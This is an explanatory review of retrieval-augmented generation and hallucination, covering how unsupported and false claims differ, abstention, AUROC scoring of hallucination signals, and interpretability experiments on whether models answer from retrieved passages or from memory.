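# Retrieval-augmented generation and hallucination, compared with answering from memory alone

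## Answering with and without retrieved text

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Before the model answers, a search system finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model continues. One reason to do this is that language models hallucinate, meaning they state as fact things that are false or that no source they were given supports. A model with a source should hallucinate less often. Whether it does depends partly on what the passage changes inside the model and partly on which kind of error one counts.

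The alternative is closed-book answering, in which the model gets only the question. It must answer from parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate the risk in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

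The running example here is an easier question, where the Irish poet Eavan Boland was born (Dublin). Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, took it from a dataset of 1,209 factual prompts, where it appears as a sentence to complete: "Eavan Boland was born in". The dataset also records how an unnamed model completed the sentence without a retrieved passage. The model wrote Dublin, Ireland, and then the year 1971, but Boland was born in 1944. A single closed-book answer can therefore contain both a true claim and a false one, so some evaluations split an answer into separate claims before judging it.

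### The steps of retrieval-augmented generation

Before anyone asks a question, developers build an index. They cut a collection of documents into short passages, and a neural network (the encoder) turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

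A second encoder turns the question into a vector of the same length as the passage vectors. The search system scores a passage by multiplying its vector with the question's vector, number by number, and adding up the products. It keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores; Lewis and colleagues kept five or ten in training. A high score makes it likely that a passage bears on the question but does not guarantee that it contains the answer.

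Many systems therefore add a ranking step, in which a slower model compares the question with each fetched passage more closely and reorders the list. The remaining passages are still a mixture, which Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, divide into relevant, distracting and random documents. Relevant documents contain the answer or directly support it. Distracting documents, such as a passage about Boland's teaching career, resemble the question but don't support the answer. Random documents neither resemble the question nor support the answer. Retrieved text that contains enough information to answer the question is called sufficient context.

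The prompt Wadhwa and colleagues used starts with five short passages, followed by an instruction to use "the context information and not prior knowledge" and then the sentence about Boland to complete. They had GPT-4 write the passages instead of retrieving them with a search. Each passage is about twenty words long, and exactly one contains the word "Dublin". This lets an experimenter control what the model sees, but the text is much tidier than what a search engine returns.

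In the last step, generation, the model draws its answer from a distribution that Yeh and Li write as p(Y | I, q, S), the probability of each possible answer Y given the instruction I, the question q and the set of retrieved documents S. Closed-book answering works the same way but without S. If the same model answers both times, its weights are identical, so any difference in an answer's probability comes from the prompt.

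RAG got its name from Lewis and colleagues, whose system differed from this outline in one respect. Their generator, a 400-million-parameter model named BART, processed each passage separately, and the system then averaged the results, weighting each passage by its search score. Suppose two passages have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the generator gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.9 with the first and 0.2 with the second (invented figures). The combined probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. They also trained the question encoder and the generator together, so that the search adapted to the task. Today's assistants usually receive search results as text in the prompt, and the model decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, answers established facts directly, and may search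 several times in one turn. OpenAI describes a similar choice for GPT-6.2 Astra, which can also refine its searches as results come in, and Google's Gemini writes its own queries and attaches citations to parts of the answer. The same assistant may answer one question closed-book and the next from retrieved text. It might answer the question about Boland's birthplace either way, because the birthplace is an established fact, but Anthropic's sample response shows Claude searching for a similar fact, the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon.

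### Unsupported claims and false claims

Once there is a passage in the prompt, a reader can check the answer against two things, the passage and the world. An unsupported claim is one that the retrieved text does not back, whether or not it is true. A false claim is wrong about the world, whether or not the retrieved text backs it. Four conditions of the running example pull the two apart:

- no passage at all;
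- the passage from Wadhwa and colleagues that names Dublin;
- an unrelated passage, say on the tides in the Bay of Fundy;
- an invented passage, false on purpose, that names Cork as Boland's birthplace.

The Cork passage uses an established experimental method. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) describes placing a counterfactual "Milan" in the text given to the model ATLAS. If ATLAS then answers "Milan", it has relied on the text rather than its memory.

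| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The retrieved text backs it** | Dublin passage, answer "Dublin" | Invented Cork passage, answer "Cork" |
| **The retrieved text does not back it** | Unrelated passage, answer "Dublin"; or invented Cork passage, answer "Dublin" | Unrelated passage, answer "Cork" |

A closed-book answer has no retrieved passage, so its claims can be judged only on whether they are true, not on whether a passage supports them. Here, "Dublin" is true and "in 1971" is false.

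Researchers have used the word "hallucination" for both the bottom row and the right-hand column. In work on automatic summaries, it meant the bottom row. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) applies the word to any span of a summary that the input document does not support. Paraphrases and things a reader can infer from the document do not count, so "Boland was born in Ireland" would not be a hallucination given the Dublin passage. The paper also separates intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the source lacks. "Dublin" is intrinsic when the passage names Cork and extrinsic when the passage is about tides. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adds that extrinsic material is not always wrong and can be helpful, but that most of the literature treats it with caution because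 nobody can verify it from the source.

Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, use "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods, which are in the right-hand column. They also use "extrinsic" differently, to describe a hallucination that contradicts the training data or external reality. The two traditions' definitions of hallucination overlap only in the bottom-right cell.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state the two criteria as rules for checking an answer against a reference text. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual-correctness rule, it is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference contradicts, or any specific claim (a name, a date, a number) that is untrue. If the reference is the single word "Dublin"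 and the answer is "Dublin, in 1944", the faithfulness rule flags the answer because the reference does not include the year. The factual-correctness rule does not flag it, provided the year is correct.

Their R is the short answer key from a question-and-answer dataset, which it is reasonable to presume is right, unlike a search result. If the Cork passage took the place of R, the factual-correctness rule would mark the correct answer "Dublin" as wrong, because the passage contradicts it. A test of whether a RAG answer is true therefore has to check it against an independent record, not the retrieved text.

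In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) hold that every use of the word presupposes a reference world, which fixes what counts as true, and a conflict policy, which settles what happens when sources disagree. Their worked RAG case assumes that the documents are correct and override the model's memory. Under that policy, the Cork passage makes "Cork" the right answer and "Dublin" a hallucination. Under a policy in which the real world overrides the documents, the reverse is true. Their scheme also classes claims that the reference world cannot settle as "unknown", and does not count them as hallucinations. So if the tide passage is the whole reference world, "Dublin" is unknown, whereas the summarisation definition would count it as a hallucination.

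Someone who reports that 20% of closed-book answers contained false claims, and that 10% of RAG answers contained claims unsupported by the retrieved text, has compared two different kinds of error. The share of answers with false claims could be the same in both settings, for instance if the search returned pages with errors and the model repeated them accurately.

### Abstention

A model can also decline to answer, or say that the information is missing. In *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define abstention as refusing to answer a query and treat it as a matter of degree. "I don't know" is full abstention. Partial abstention mixes refusal with an answer, such as when a model says it does not know where Boland was born but guesses Dublin. Researchers who count hallucinations have to decide whether to treat that guess as a claim.

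Researchers disagree about what a model should do with the tide passage. Wen and colleagues say a system should abstain in some situations, including when the context is irrelevant or insufficient. Yeh and Li say an ideal model would point out that the evidence is missing and still answer if it knows enough on its own. The instruction in the prompt can settle the question. Wadhwa and colleagues used wording that rules out prior knowledge, so answering "Dublin" would break their instruction even though it is true. Such an instruction makes sense for a law firm that wants every sentence traceable to a document, but not for someone who wants to settle a quiz question.

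Abstentions fall outside all four cells of the table, and they can change a hallucination rate substantially. In another invented example, a model answering 100 questions closed-book gets 60 right and 40 wrong. With retrieval, it gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its rate of false answers falls from 40% to 10% of all questions, or to 14% of the questions it answered, but it gives no more correct answers than before. Kalai and colleagues note that most benchmarks instead favour guessing, because they award a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an "I don't know", so a guess can never score worse than an abstention.

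### How the question passes through a model

Nearly all these models are transformers, and most of the evidence about how they work internally refers to the same few parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how those parts are arranged.

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Eavan Boland was born in" might become "E", "avan", "Boland", "was", "born" and "in"; the exact cuts differ from model to model. For each token the model looks up a starting vector. A stack of layers then works on these vectors (GPT-3 had 96 layers), and each layer has two components, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward layer. Neither replaces the vector. Both compute something from it and add the result:

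vector after the layer = vector before + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between tokens. At the token "in", a head gives a weight to that token and every token before it, and the weights add up to 1. If "Boland" gets 0.8, most of what the head adds to the hidden state of "in" comes from the hidden state of "Boland". A large weight shows where the information came from but not what it was, because a separate set of numbers in the head determines what the head carries over.

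The feed-forward layer processes each token separately. Many researchers think these layers store much of the model's parametric knowledge, which suggests how it might produce the closed-book answer. Heads in early layers would combine information from "E" and "avan" with "Boland". At "Boland", the last token of the subject's name, feed-forward layers would add information stored in the weights about this person, including the city. Later heads would carry the city to "in". The model then converts the final hidden state of "in" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. If the earlier steps worked, "Dublin" gets the highest probability. The model's components are known from its design, but this route is a hypothesis that experiments have to test. Elhage and colleagues worked mainly on toy models with no feed-forward layers, and report much less success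 in understanding those layers.

The Dublin passage gives the model a second route to the answer. Because "Dublin" is now in the prompt, an attention head at "in" can copy it without using memory. In the usual design, tokens receive information only from earlier tokens. Since the passage comes before the question, it can change the hidden states of the question's tokens, including "Boland", but not the other way around. The tide passage contains no city to copy, so only the route through memory is left. With the Cork passage, the two routes lead to different answers. Experimenters like such false passages because when memory and text both lead to Dublin, the answer doesn't show which of them produced it.

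The model appends each token it produces to the prompt and repeats the process for the next. Some token is always the most probable, even when the weights hold no reliable information, so the model can give a correct city and then an unfounded year, such as 1971. To abstain, it has to assign a higher probability to the words of an abstention than to a guess.

### AUROC, a score for hallucination signals

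Generating an answer produces many numbers, including the probability of each token, the attention weights of each head, and the hidden states. A hallucination signal is any of these numbers, or a score computed from several of them, used to predict whether an answer is a hallucination. Some signals are uncertainty scores, which measure how unsure the model is; others come from detectors trained on labelled examples.

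The usual measure of a signal's quality is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the signal ranks a random hallucinated answer as riskier than a random sound one. Suppose a signal gives these risk scores to seven answers (all invented):

- hallucinated answers: 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4
- sound answers: 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1

Three hallucinated and four sound answers make 12 pairs. The hallucinated answer scored 0.9 outranks all four sound ones, and those scored 0.6 and 0.4 outrank three each. The hallucinated answer therefore ranks higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If the signal had ranked the seven answers in reverse order, the hallucinated answer would have ranked higher in only 2 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.17. When the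 AUROC is below 0.5, the answers the signal marks as safest are the most likely to be hallucinations.

AUROC does not set a threshold, so anyone who uses the signal in practice has to choose one. In the example above, a threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three hallucinations and wrongly flags one of the four sound answers. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three hallucinations and wrongly flags the same one sound answer. The ROC curve plots the share of hallucinations caught against the share of sound answers wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the share of pairs in which the hallucination scores higher than the sound answer.

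AUROC also depends on how the labels define hallucination. Suppose the sound answer that scored 0.7 was "Dublin", which the model gave from memory when it was shown the tide passage. It was labelled sound because it is true. Under a definition that requires support from the passage, it counts as a hallucination. The hallucinated answers then score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the sound ones score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The hallucinated answer now has the higher score in all 12 pairs, so the AUROC rises from 0.83 to 1 although no score has changed.

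## What retrieved text changes inside the model

When the passage and the model's memory both give the same answer, such as "Dublin", researchers have to look inside the model to find out which one it used. Some damage or replace one part of the computation and measure how much the answer's probability changes. Others compare the model's hidden states with and without a passage. The two approaches have led to seemingly contradictory conclusions. One is that a model given a passage barely uses its memory, and the other is that its last layers favour memory over the passage.

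### Causal tracing and attention knockout

Causal tracing runs the same prompt three times. In the clean run, the model processes "Eavan Boland was born in" as usual while the experimenter stores the output of every layer at every token. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of "Eavan Boland", which hides whom the sentence is about, and the probability of "Dublin" falls. The third run repeats the corrupted one, noise included, except that at one token and one layer the experimenter puts back the stored value from the clean run. If "Dublin" becomes likely again, that value carried information the answer depends on. The size of the recovery is the indirect effect:

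indirect effect = P(answer) in the restored run − P(answer) in the corrupted run

Suppose "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run, and restoring one feed-forward output at "Boland" raises it to 0.25 (invented figures). The indirect effect is the increase of 0.20. Repeating the restoration at every token and layer gives a map of indirect effects, and averaging the maps of many prompts gives the average indirect effect. The size of the effect depends partly on how much the noise lowered the probability. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) therefore divides it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which here gives 0.20 / 0.55, or 36%. In all four models traced there, facts recalled without a passage depended on the same two sites. One was the last token of the subject in the early-to-middle layers, mainly in the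 feed-forward part. The other was the position of the answer in the upper layers, mainly in attention.

Attention knockout removes a connection instead of repairing one. An attention head computes a score for each token it can draw on, then converts the scores into weights. The experimenter sets the score that links "in" to "Boland" to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero, so "in" receives nothing directly from "Boland". A large fall in the probability of "Dublin" shows that the model needed this connection. A small fall could mean that the model did not use the connection or that it had another route to the same answer.

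When the model has no retrieved passage, both methods support the previous section's account of how it recalls facts from memory. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. In the middle layers, attention carried the subject to the last token, and from there on feed-forward layers raised the scores of all the possible answers. In late layers, attention lowered the scores of answers the model had already listed, so having a word in the prompt can make the model less likely to produce it as well as more likely.

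### Llama-2 and Phi-2 with and without a passage

Wadhwa and colleagues applied both methods to two open models from 2023, Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion), with and without the passages GPT-4 had written. Tracing with passages was slow, so they used 50 randomly chosen prompts. In Llama-2, the average indirect effect of the feed-forward layers at the last subject token fell from 0.2 without a passage to 0.0375 with one. They report the same pattern in Phi-2 and conclude that the subject no longer triggers recall of parametric knowledge when a passage is present.

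However, the two figures come from different tests. The noise covered only the subject when there was no passage, but it covered both the subject and the whole passage, about a hundred words, when there was one. Restoring one value at "Boland" repairs most of the damage in the first case but leaves a long stretch of noise in the second. That noise could keep "Dublin" improbable even if recall at "Boland" worked perfectly. The figure with a passage could also overstate the contribution of memory. The passage comes before the question, so the restored value at "Boland" may already contain information from the passage, and some of the remaining 0.0375 may not come from memory. Dividing each figure by the gap between clean and corrupted runs would have removed part of the problem, but Wadhwa and colleagues did not do this.

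In the knockout experiments, blocking attention from the last token to the subject reduced the answer's probability by 95% in Llama-2 and nearly 60% in Phi-2 when there was no passage, but by less than 5% in both models when there was one. Blocking attention to the answer token in the passage reduced the probability by 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2.

So the model needs the direct link to the question's subject only when it has no passage. Memory may still be active when there is a passage, though. The two agree, so either can supply "Dublin" if the experimenter cuts off the other. The sample passages also name Boland several times, and the model could recall her birthplace from those mentions, which the block doesn't affect. The result of blocking the answer token is similarly inconclusive. At least three quarters of the probability remained, perhaps because later words in the passage already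 carried that information, or because memory supplied the answer.

Wadhwa and colleagues also measured how much each token contributes to the last token through attention. They multiplied the attention weight by the vector the head carries over, and took the length of the result. These are the means of the largest 5% of contributions:

| Contribution to the last token | Llama-2 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
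| Subject, no passage | 9.0 | 72.6 |
| Subject, with passage | 5.6 | 10.7 |
| Answer token in the passage | 7.1 | 20.9 |

The paper describes the answer token's contribution as five times the subject's, but its reported means give a ratio of 1.3 in Llama-2 and 2 in Phi-2. The subject's contribution falls when a passage is present, by a factor of 1.6 in one model and nearly 7 in the other. But an attention head's weights always add up to 1, so a hundred extra words would take some attention away from the subject even if they were irrelevant. Testing an irrelevant passage of the same length would have shown how much of the fall was due to the content.

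A short follow-up by largely the same group makes the numbers even less certain. Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, report that the indirect effect at the subject fell about tenfold in Llama-2 and 35-fold in Phi-2. They also attribute the 20% and 25% drops to blocking the subject without a passage, for which the first paper gives 95% and nearly 60%. Both papers report a drop of less than 5% with a passage, and in both the subject matters much less once the passage is there, but the exact ratios are not reliable enough to quote.

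The setup also encouraged models to rely on the passage, since the prompt ruled out prior knowledge and the passage always contained the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues left instruction-tuned models, the kind people usually talk to, for later work.

### When the passage is false

Farahani and Johansson used false passages to separate the two routes in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*. They studied ATLAS, a model trained together with its search system, and kept only questions it answered correctly both with and without a passage. Whenever it then gave the false answer, it did so despite having the true one in memory. Their outcome measure was

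log [ P(false answer) / P(true answer) ]

which is zero when the two are equally likely and positive when the passage is ahead. They ran the model on the true passage, then transplanted single internal values from a run in which the passage contained the false answer. Values at the answer's own tokens moved the outcome strongly. Values at the other words of the passage hardly moved it.

In a second experiment, Farahani and Johansson kept the false answer in the passage and added noise either to the subject's name or to the words that express the relation, such as "capital of". Both kinds of noise made the model less likely to copy the answer, by similar amounts. The subject and relation tokens had the largest effect in early layers, and the effect shifted towards the answer in later layers. They interpret this as the model checking whether the passage is relevant and then extracting the answer.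 The check can be crude, as when they asked for the capital of Sweden. The model still answered "Stockholm" when the passage said Milan had become the capital of Italy, but it answered "Milan", with a probability of 0.98, when the passage said only that Milan had become well known in Sweden.

Most of these passages were fill-in-the-blank sentences, although a check with documents from ATLAS's own search gave similar results. The larger limitation is that ATLAS differs from ordinary language models. It processes the passage in one component (an encoder) and writes the answer in another (a decoder), and it was trained to cope with bad search results. Farahani and Johansson say it is unclear whether ordinary language models with a passage in the prompt behave the same way.

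With a third colleague, they later tried to switch models between the two routes. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, worked with three small instruction-tuned models, Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2 1B. They collected hidden states for two kinds of sentence. In terms of the running example, one kind says that Boland was born in Cork, and the other mentions Cork in connection with something else, such as its gardens. The average state for the irrelevant sentences minus the average for the relevant ones gives a vector v. They then added a multiple of it to the hidden state h of chosen tokens as the model ran:

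new h = h + αv

A positive α makes the passage look less relevant, and a negative α makes it look more relevant. Without the intervention, an authoritative false passage reduced correct answers to nearly zero. Applying α = 30 to the false answer's tokens in an early layer raised correct answers on PopQA (a set of questions about often obscure people and things) to 66% in Gemma2-2B and 25% in OLMo-2. Attention to the false answer collapsed and attention to the subject rose. The passage had therefore not erased the memory. However, this does not show that memory takes part when nobody intervenes, because a model that can't use the passage is close to answering closed-book.

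The title's claim that copying is easier to induce is based on how mild an intervention it needs. For copying, α = −3 was enough, it worked at several positions in the prompt, and the text stayed fluent. Restoring recall took ten times the strength, worked only at the false answer's tokens, and made the output much less fluent. Copying did not have a higher success rate, however. When given vague sentences that the models normally disregarded, Gemma2-2B copied at most 34% of the time on PopQA. The prompt also told the models to copy an answer from the passage if it contained one.

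### Attention heads that copy and heads that recall

If the passage and the model's memory compete to shape the answer, particular attention heads might determine which one the model uses. There is good evidence that a few heads specialise in copying. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports "retrieval heads" in every model tested that could handle long prompts. They are present before developers train a model to follow instructions. When the model is about to copy a word from the prompt, a retrieval head concentrates its attention on that word's earlier occurrence. According to *DySCO* (2026), fewer than 5% of a model's heads do this.

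Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for the components that Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 need when they answer from a passage and when they answer from memory. They used causal tracing in reverse, starting from a clean run, replacing one component's output with its value from a corrupted run, and recording how improbable the answer became. They then looked for the smallest group of components whose replacement stopped the model from giving the answer. For answers from the passage, replacing about ten attention heads was enough. For answers from memory, it took more than thirty, feed-forward layers mattered more, and few of the most important components were the same. ReDeEP, a hallucination detector covered in the next section, relies on a similar division between components.

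However, Basu and colleagues tested competing answers from the passage and memory in only one of their two conditions. In the passage condition, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one (New York for Seattle). In the memory condition, they replaced it with something meaningless, such as a dash, so the passage contained no competing answer. They also found that the heads that locate the answer in a passage kept attending to it strongly even when the model answered from memory. High attention to a passage therefore doesn't prove that the answer came from it.

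In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts that contradict a known fact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from memory. In GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, they traced the outcome to a few attention heads that attended to "Google" and raised or lowered its likelihood, while the strength of "Apple" stayed about the same.

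Two groups repeated the work in 2025. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, first had to filter the data, because GPT-2 small gave the true answer as its top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts it was supposed to know. They then reproduced the main results on both original models. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were much less specialised. One head strongly promoted the false answer, but many heads contributed to the true one. When they turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), the false answer's score dropped markedly. Part of the original effect seems to come from completing a repeated sentence, which RAG prompts don't usually require.

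*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the attention heads that favour true answers. Strengthening them could also suppress correct facts, which suggests that they reduce copying in general rather than target falsehoods. If so, strengthening such a head might help a model avoid copying the error in the Cork passage, but would also make it less likely to copy "Dublin" from a correct passage. The heads' effect also varied with the subject area, especially in larger models.

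The form of the passage matters too. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compares a one-sentence falsehood with a coherent paragraph that supports the same falsehood, mainly in Gemma-2b. Two of the four attention heads that most influenced the passage's answer in the one-sentence test had the opposite effect in the paragraph test. Switching off one of them raised the probability of the passage's answer by 0.13 with the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. Four heads in one small model are limited evidence, but the paragraph test is closer to RAG because retrieved passages are paragraphs. Interventions also interfered with one another. With the false paragraph in the prompt, the answer from memory had a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the most helpful component raised it to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24, but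 intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) is the widest test. It repeats, on 31 models, a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick. The largest model is Qwen3-32B. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, though the correlation was moderate (0.53 over all relations). Part of the reason is that small models remember fewer facts. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name any author in the book questions even without a false statement in the prompt, so their following the prompt does not show a preference for it over memory.

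Other factors moved the balance at least as much as size:

- Changing only the wording of the question shifted the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points, in Qwen3-14B.
- Training after the base model lowered reliance on memory by about 13 points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by about 21 in Ministral-3 Instruct.
- Replacing the false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens increased copying in all 31 models.
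- Placing 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised copying in Pythia 2.8B from 29% to 93%. In some newer models the same filler reduced it by more than 20 points.

A model therefore doesn't give a passage a fixed weight relative to its memory, and a finding from one prompt template may not hold if the wording changes. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) observes that studies of circuits rarely cover retrieval. Most of the work on attention heads uses one planted sentence. A later section covers how models behave with realistic conflicting passages.

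### Hidden states with relevant, distracting and random documents

Yeh and Li studied larger and newer models with text from a real search. They sampled 200 questions from each of four datasets and gave them to Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B. Each model first answered from memory alone, and Yeh and Li labelled the questions it got right as easy for that model and the rest as hard. For Gemma3-27B on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, 150 were easy and 50 were hard.

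Yeh and Li retrieved 20 documents per question from a 1.4-trillion-token collection and used GPT-5 to sort them into relevant and distracting ones. They took random documents from the search results for a different question. They recorded the hidden state of the last token in the prompt because the model computes the start of its answer from that state. They compared thousands of these states using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the states differ most, and plotted each state as a point along two of those directions.

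Yeh and Li found that relevant documents left the model's final state close to where it was with no document, even though they bring in useful information, while random documents moved it far away. The further the state moved, the more often the model abstained. When a prompt contained one relevant document and three distracting or random ones, the state stayed close to where it was with the relevant document alone.

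In Llama4-17B on TriviaQA, the model's internal states for relevant, distracting and random documents were hard to tell apart at layer 12. By layer 23, the states for random documents formed their own cluster. Those for relevant and distracting documents remained mixed until about layer 35 and had not fully separated even at the final layer. The states for prompts with no document began far from all the others. After layer 35, the states for relevant documents moved towards them, and by layer 46 the two were close. Yeh and Li infer that the later layers increasingly emphasise parametric knowledge, which weakens the document's influence.

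A two-dimensional plot can hide differences, so they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to separate two sets of states with a flat boundary. The probe almost perfectly separated states with no document from states with a relevant one. The states lay closer to the boundary than in the comparison with random documents. For Gemma3-27B on TriviaQA, the average distance was 0.31 with relevant documents and 0.78 with random ones. A relevant document therefore changes the final state slightly but consistently.

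### Correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Yeh and Li also compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions, meaning the models before their developers trained them to follow instructions. The base versions showed hardly any drift between kinds of document. Their answers differed just as much. The figures below are percentages for Gemma3-27B on TriviaQA, with one document in the prompt:

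| Version | Document | Easy: correct | Easy: wrong | Easy: abstained | Hard: correct | Hard: wrong | Hard: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Relevant | 92.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 52.5 | 35.6 | 11.9 |
| Base | Distracting | 79.5 | 15.8 | 4.7 | 14.8 | 72.4 | 12.8 |
| Base | Random | 89.4 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 15.6 | 65.4 | 19.0 |
| Instruction-tuned | Relevant | 90.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 65.2 | 27.8 | 7.0 |
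| Instruction-tuned | Distracting | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 | 0.7 | 25.1 | 74.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | Random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 | 0 | 1.9 | 98.1 |

With a random document, the base model still answered 89.4% of the easy questions correctly. The instruction-tuned model answered 1.7% correctly and abstained on nearly all the others, although it had answered all of these questions correctly without a document. The effect was weaker in the other two models. Llama4-17B still answered about 39% of the easy questions correctly, and Qwen3-Next-80B answered 34%.

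It is hard to say whether this abstention comes from the model or the prompt. Yeh and Li publish the prompts they used to sort documents and judge answers, but not the instruction they gave the models for answering. If it told them to rely on the document, an instruction-tuned model would follow it more closely than a base model, and the table would look much as it does. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) shows how strong such an instruction can be. Its prompt told a model to answer only from the passages. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, though it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly closed-book under a different instruction. Yeh and Li's finding that instruction tuning amplifies abstention therefore holds for their unpublished prompt, but might not hold for one that invited the models to fall back on their own knowledge.

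A relevant document helped greatly on the hard questions. Answering from memory, the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B had got all of these questions wrong or left them unanswered, but when it was given a relevant document, 65.2% of its answers were correct. Llama4-17B reached 62.8% and Qwen3-Next-80B 64.5%. The three models scored between 70% and 81% on PopQA, and between 35% and 44% on StrategyQA, which needs several steps of reasoning.

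Gemma3-27B's figure is based on only 50 questions. It also does not isolate the effect of the relevant text, because some hard questions could be answered from memory. The base model answered 15.6% of the hard questions correctly even with a random document. Most of the improvement must still come from the relevant text.

Yeh and Li instead emphasise the failures, pointing out that instruction-tuned models sometimes gave more wrong answers to hard questions with relevant documents than with distracting ones. Gemma3-27B answered 27.8% of these questions wrongly with relevant documents and 25.1% with distracting ones, but it abstained about three quarters of the time when the documents were distracting. Of the answers it attempted, 30% were wrong with a relevant document and 97% with a distracting one.

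### Whether the last layers favour memory

The answers to the hard questions count against the inference that the model's memory prevails over the document in late layers. If it did, Gemma3-27B should have repeated its closed-book failures. Instead, about two thirds of its answers were correct, even though the hidden states stayed close to their no-document positions. A small drift in hidden states therefore doesn't show that the document had little effect on the answers.

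A toy calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the model answers "Dublin" if the second is positive and "Cork" if it is negative. Without a passage the state is (10, −0.1), and with the Dublin passage it is (10, 0.1). The cosine similarity of the two states, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, is 0.9998, even though the answer has changed. Real states have thousands of numbers, and principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variation. In this experiment, those directions probably reflect the difference between answering and refusing more than that between one city and another. The state Yeh and Li measured also determines only the first token of the answer. A refusal tends to open with different words from an answer, while a right and a wrong answer may well open with the same one.

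The model gives the same answer to easy questions with or without a document, so the states from which it computes that answer should end up similar. We would therefore expect a return to the no-document state however the model reaches its answer. Yeh and Li suggest that relevant documents mainly confirm what the model knows, and they support this by reporting that correct answers became more probable with a relevant document. The increase was statistically significant in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and in none of the three for Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

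The evidence that models barely use memory when given a passage is better read as showing that they barely need it. Wadhwa and colleagues found that Llama-2 and Phi-2 could do without one internal connection when a passage supplied the same answer as memory. Intervention is the right way to test what a model needs, but because both sources gave the same answer, the test could not show whether recall had stopped or was running alongside the copying. Recall could have continued, since steering experiments by Farahani and colleagues show that it remains available in small models even when the passage is false.

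The two groups also measured different things. Knockout shows whether an answer depends on a particular connection, and causal tracing shows whether restoring a stored value is enough to recover the answer. Hidden-state comparisons and probes show that the model's internal states differ between two conditions, but not whether the model uses the difference. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes probing as correlational for this reason, and presents interventions as the way to overcome that limit.

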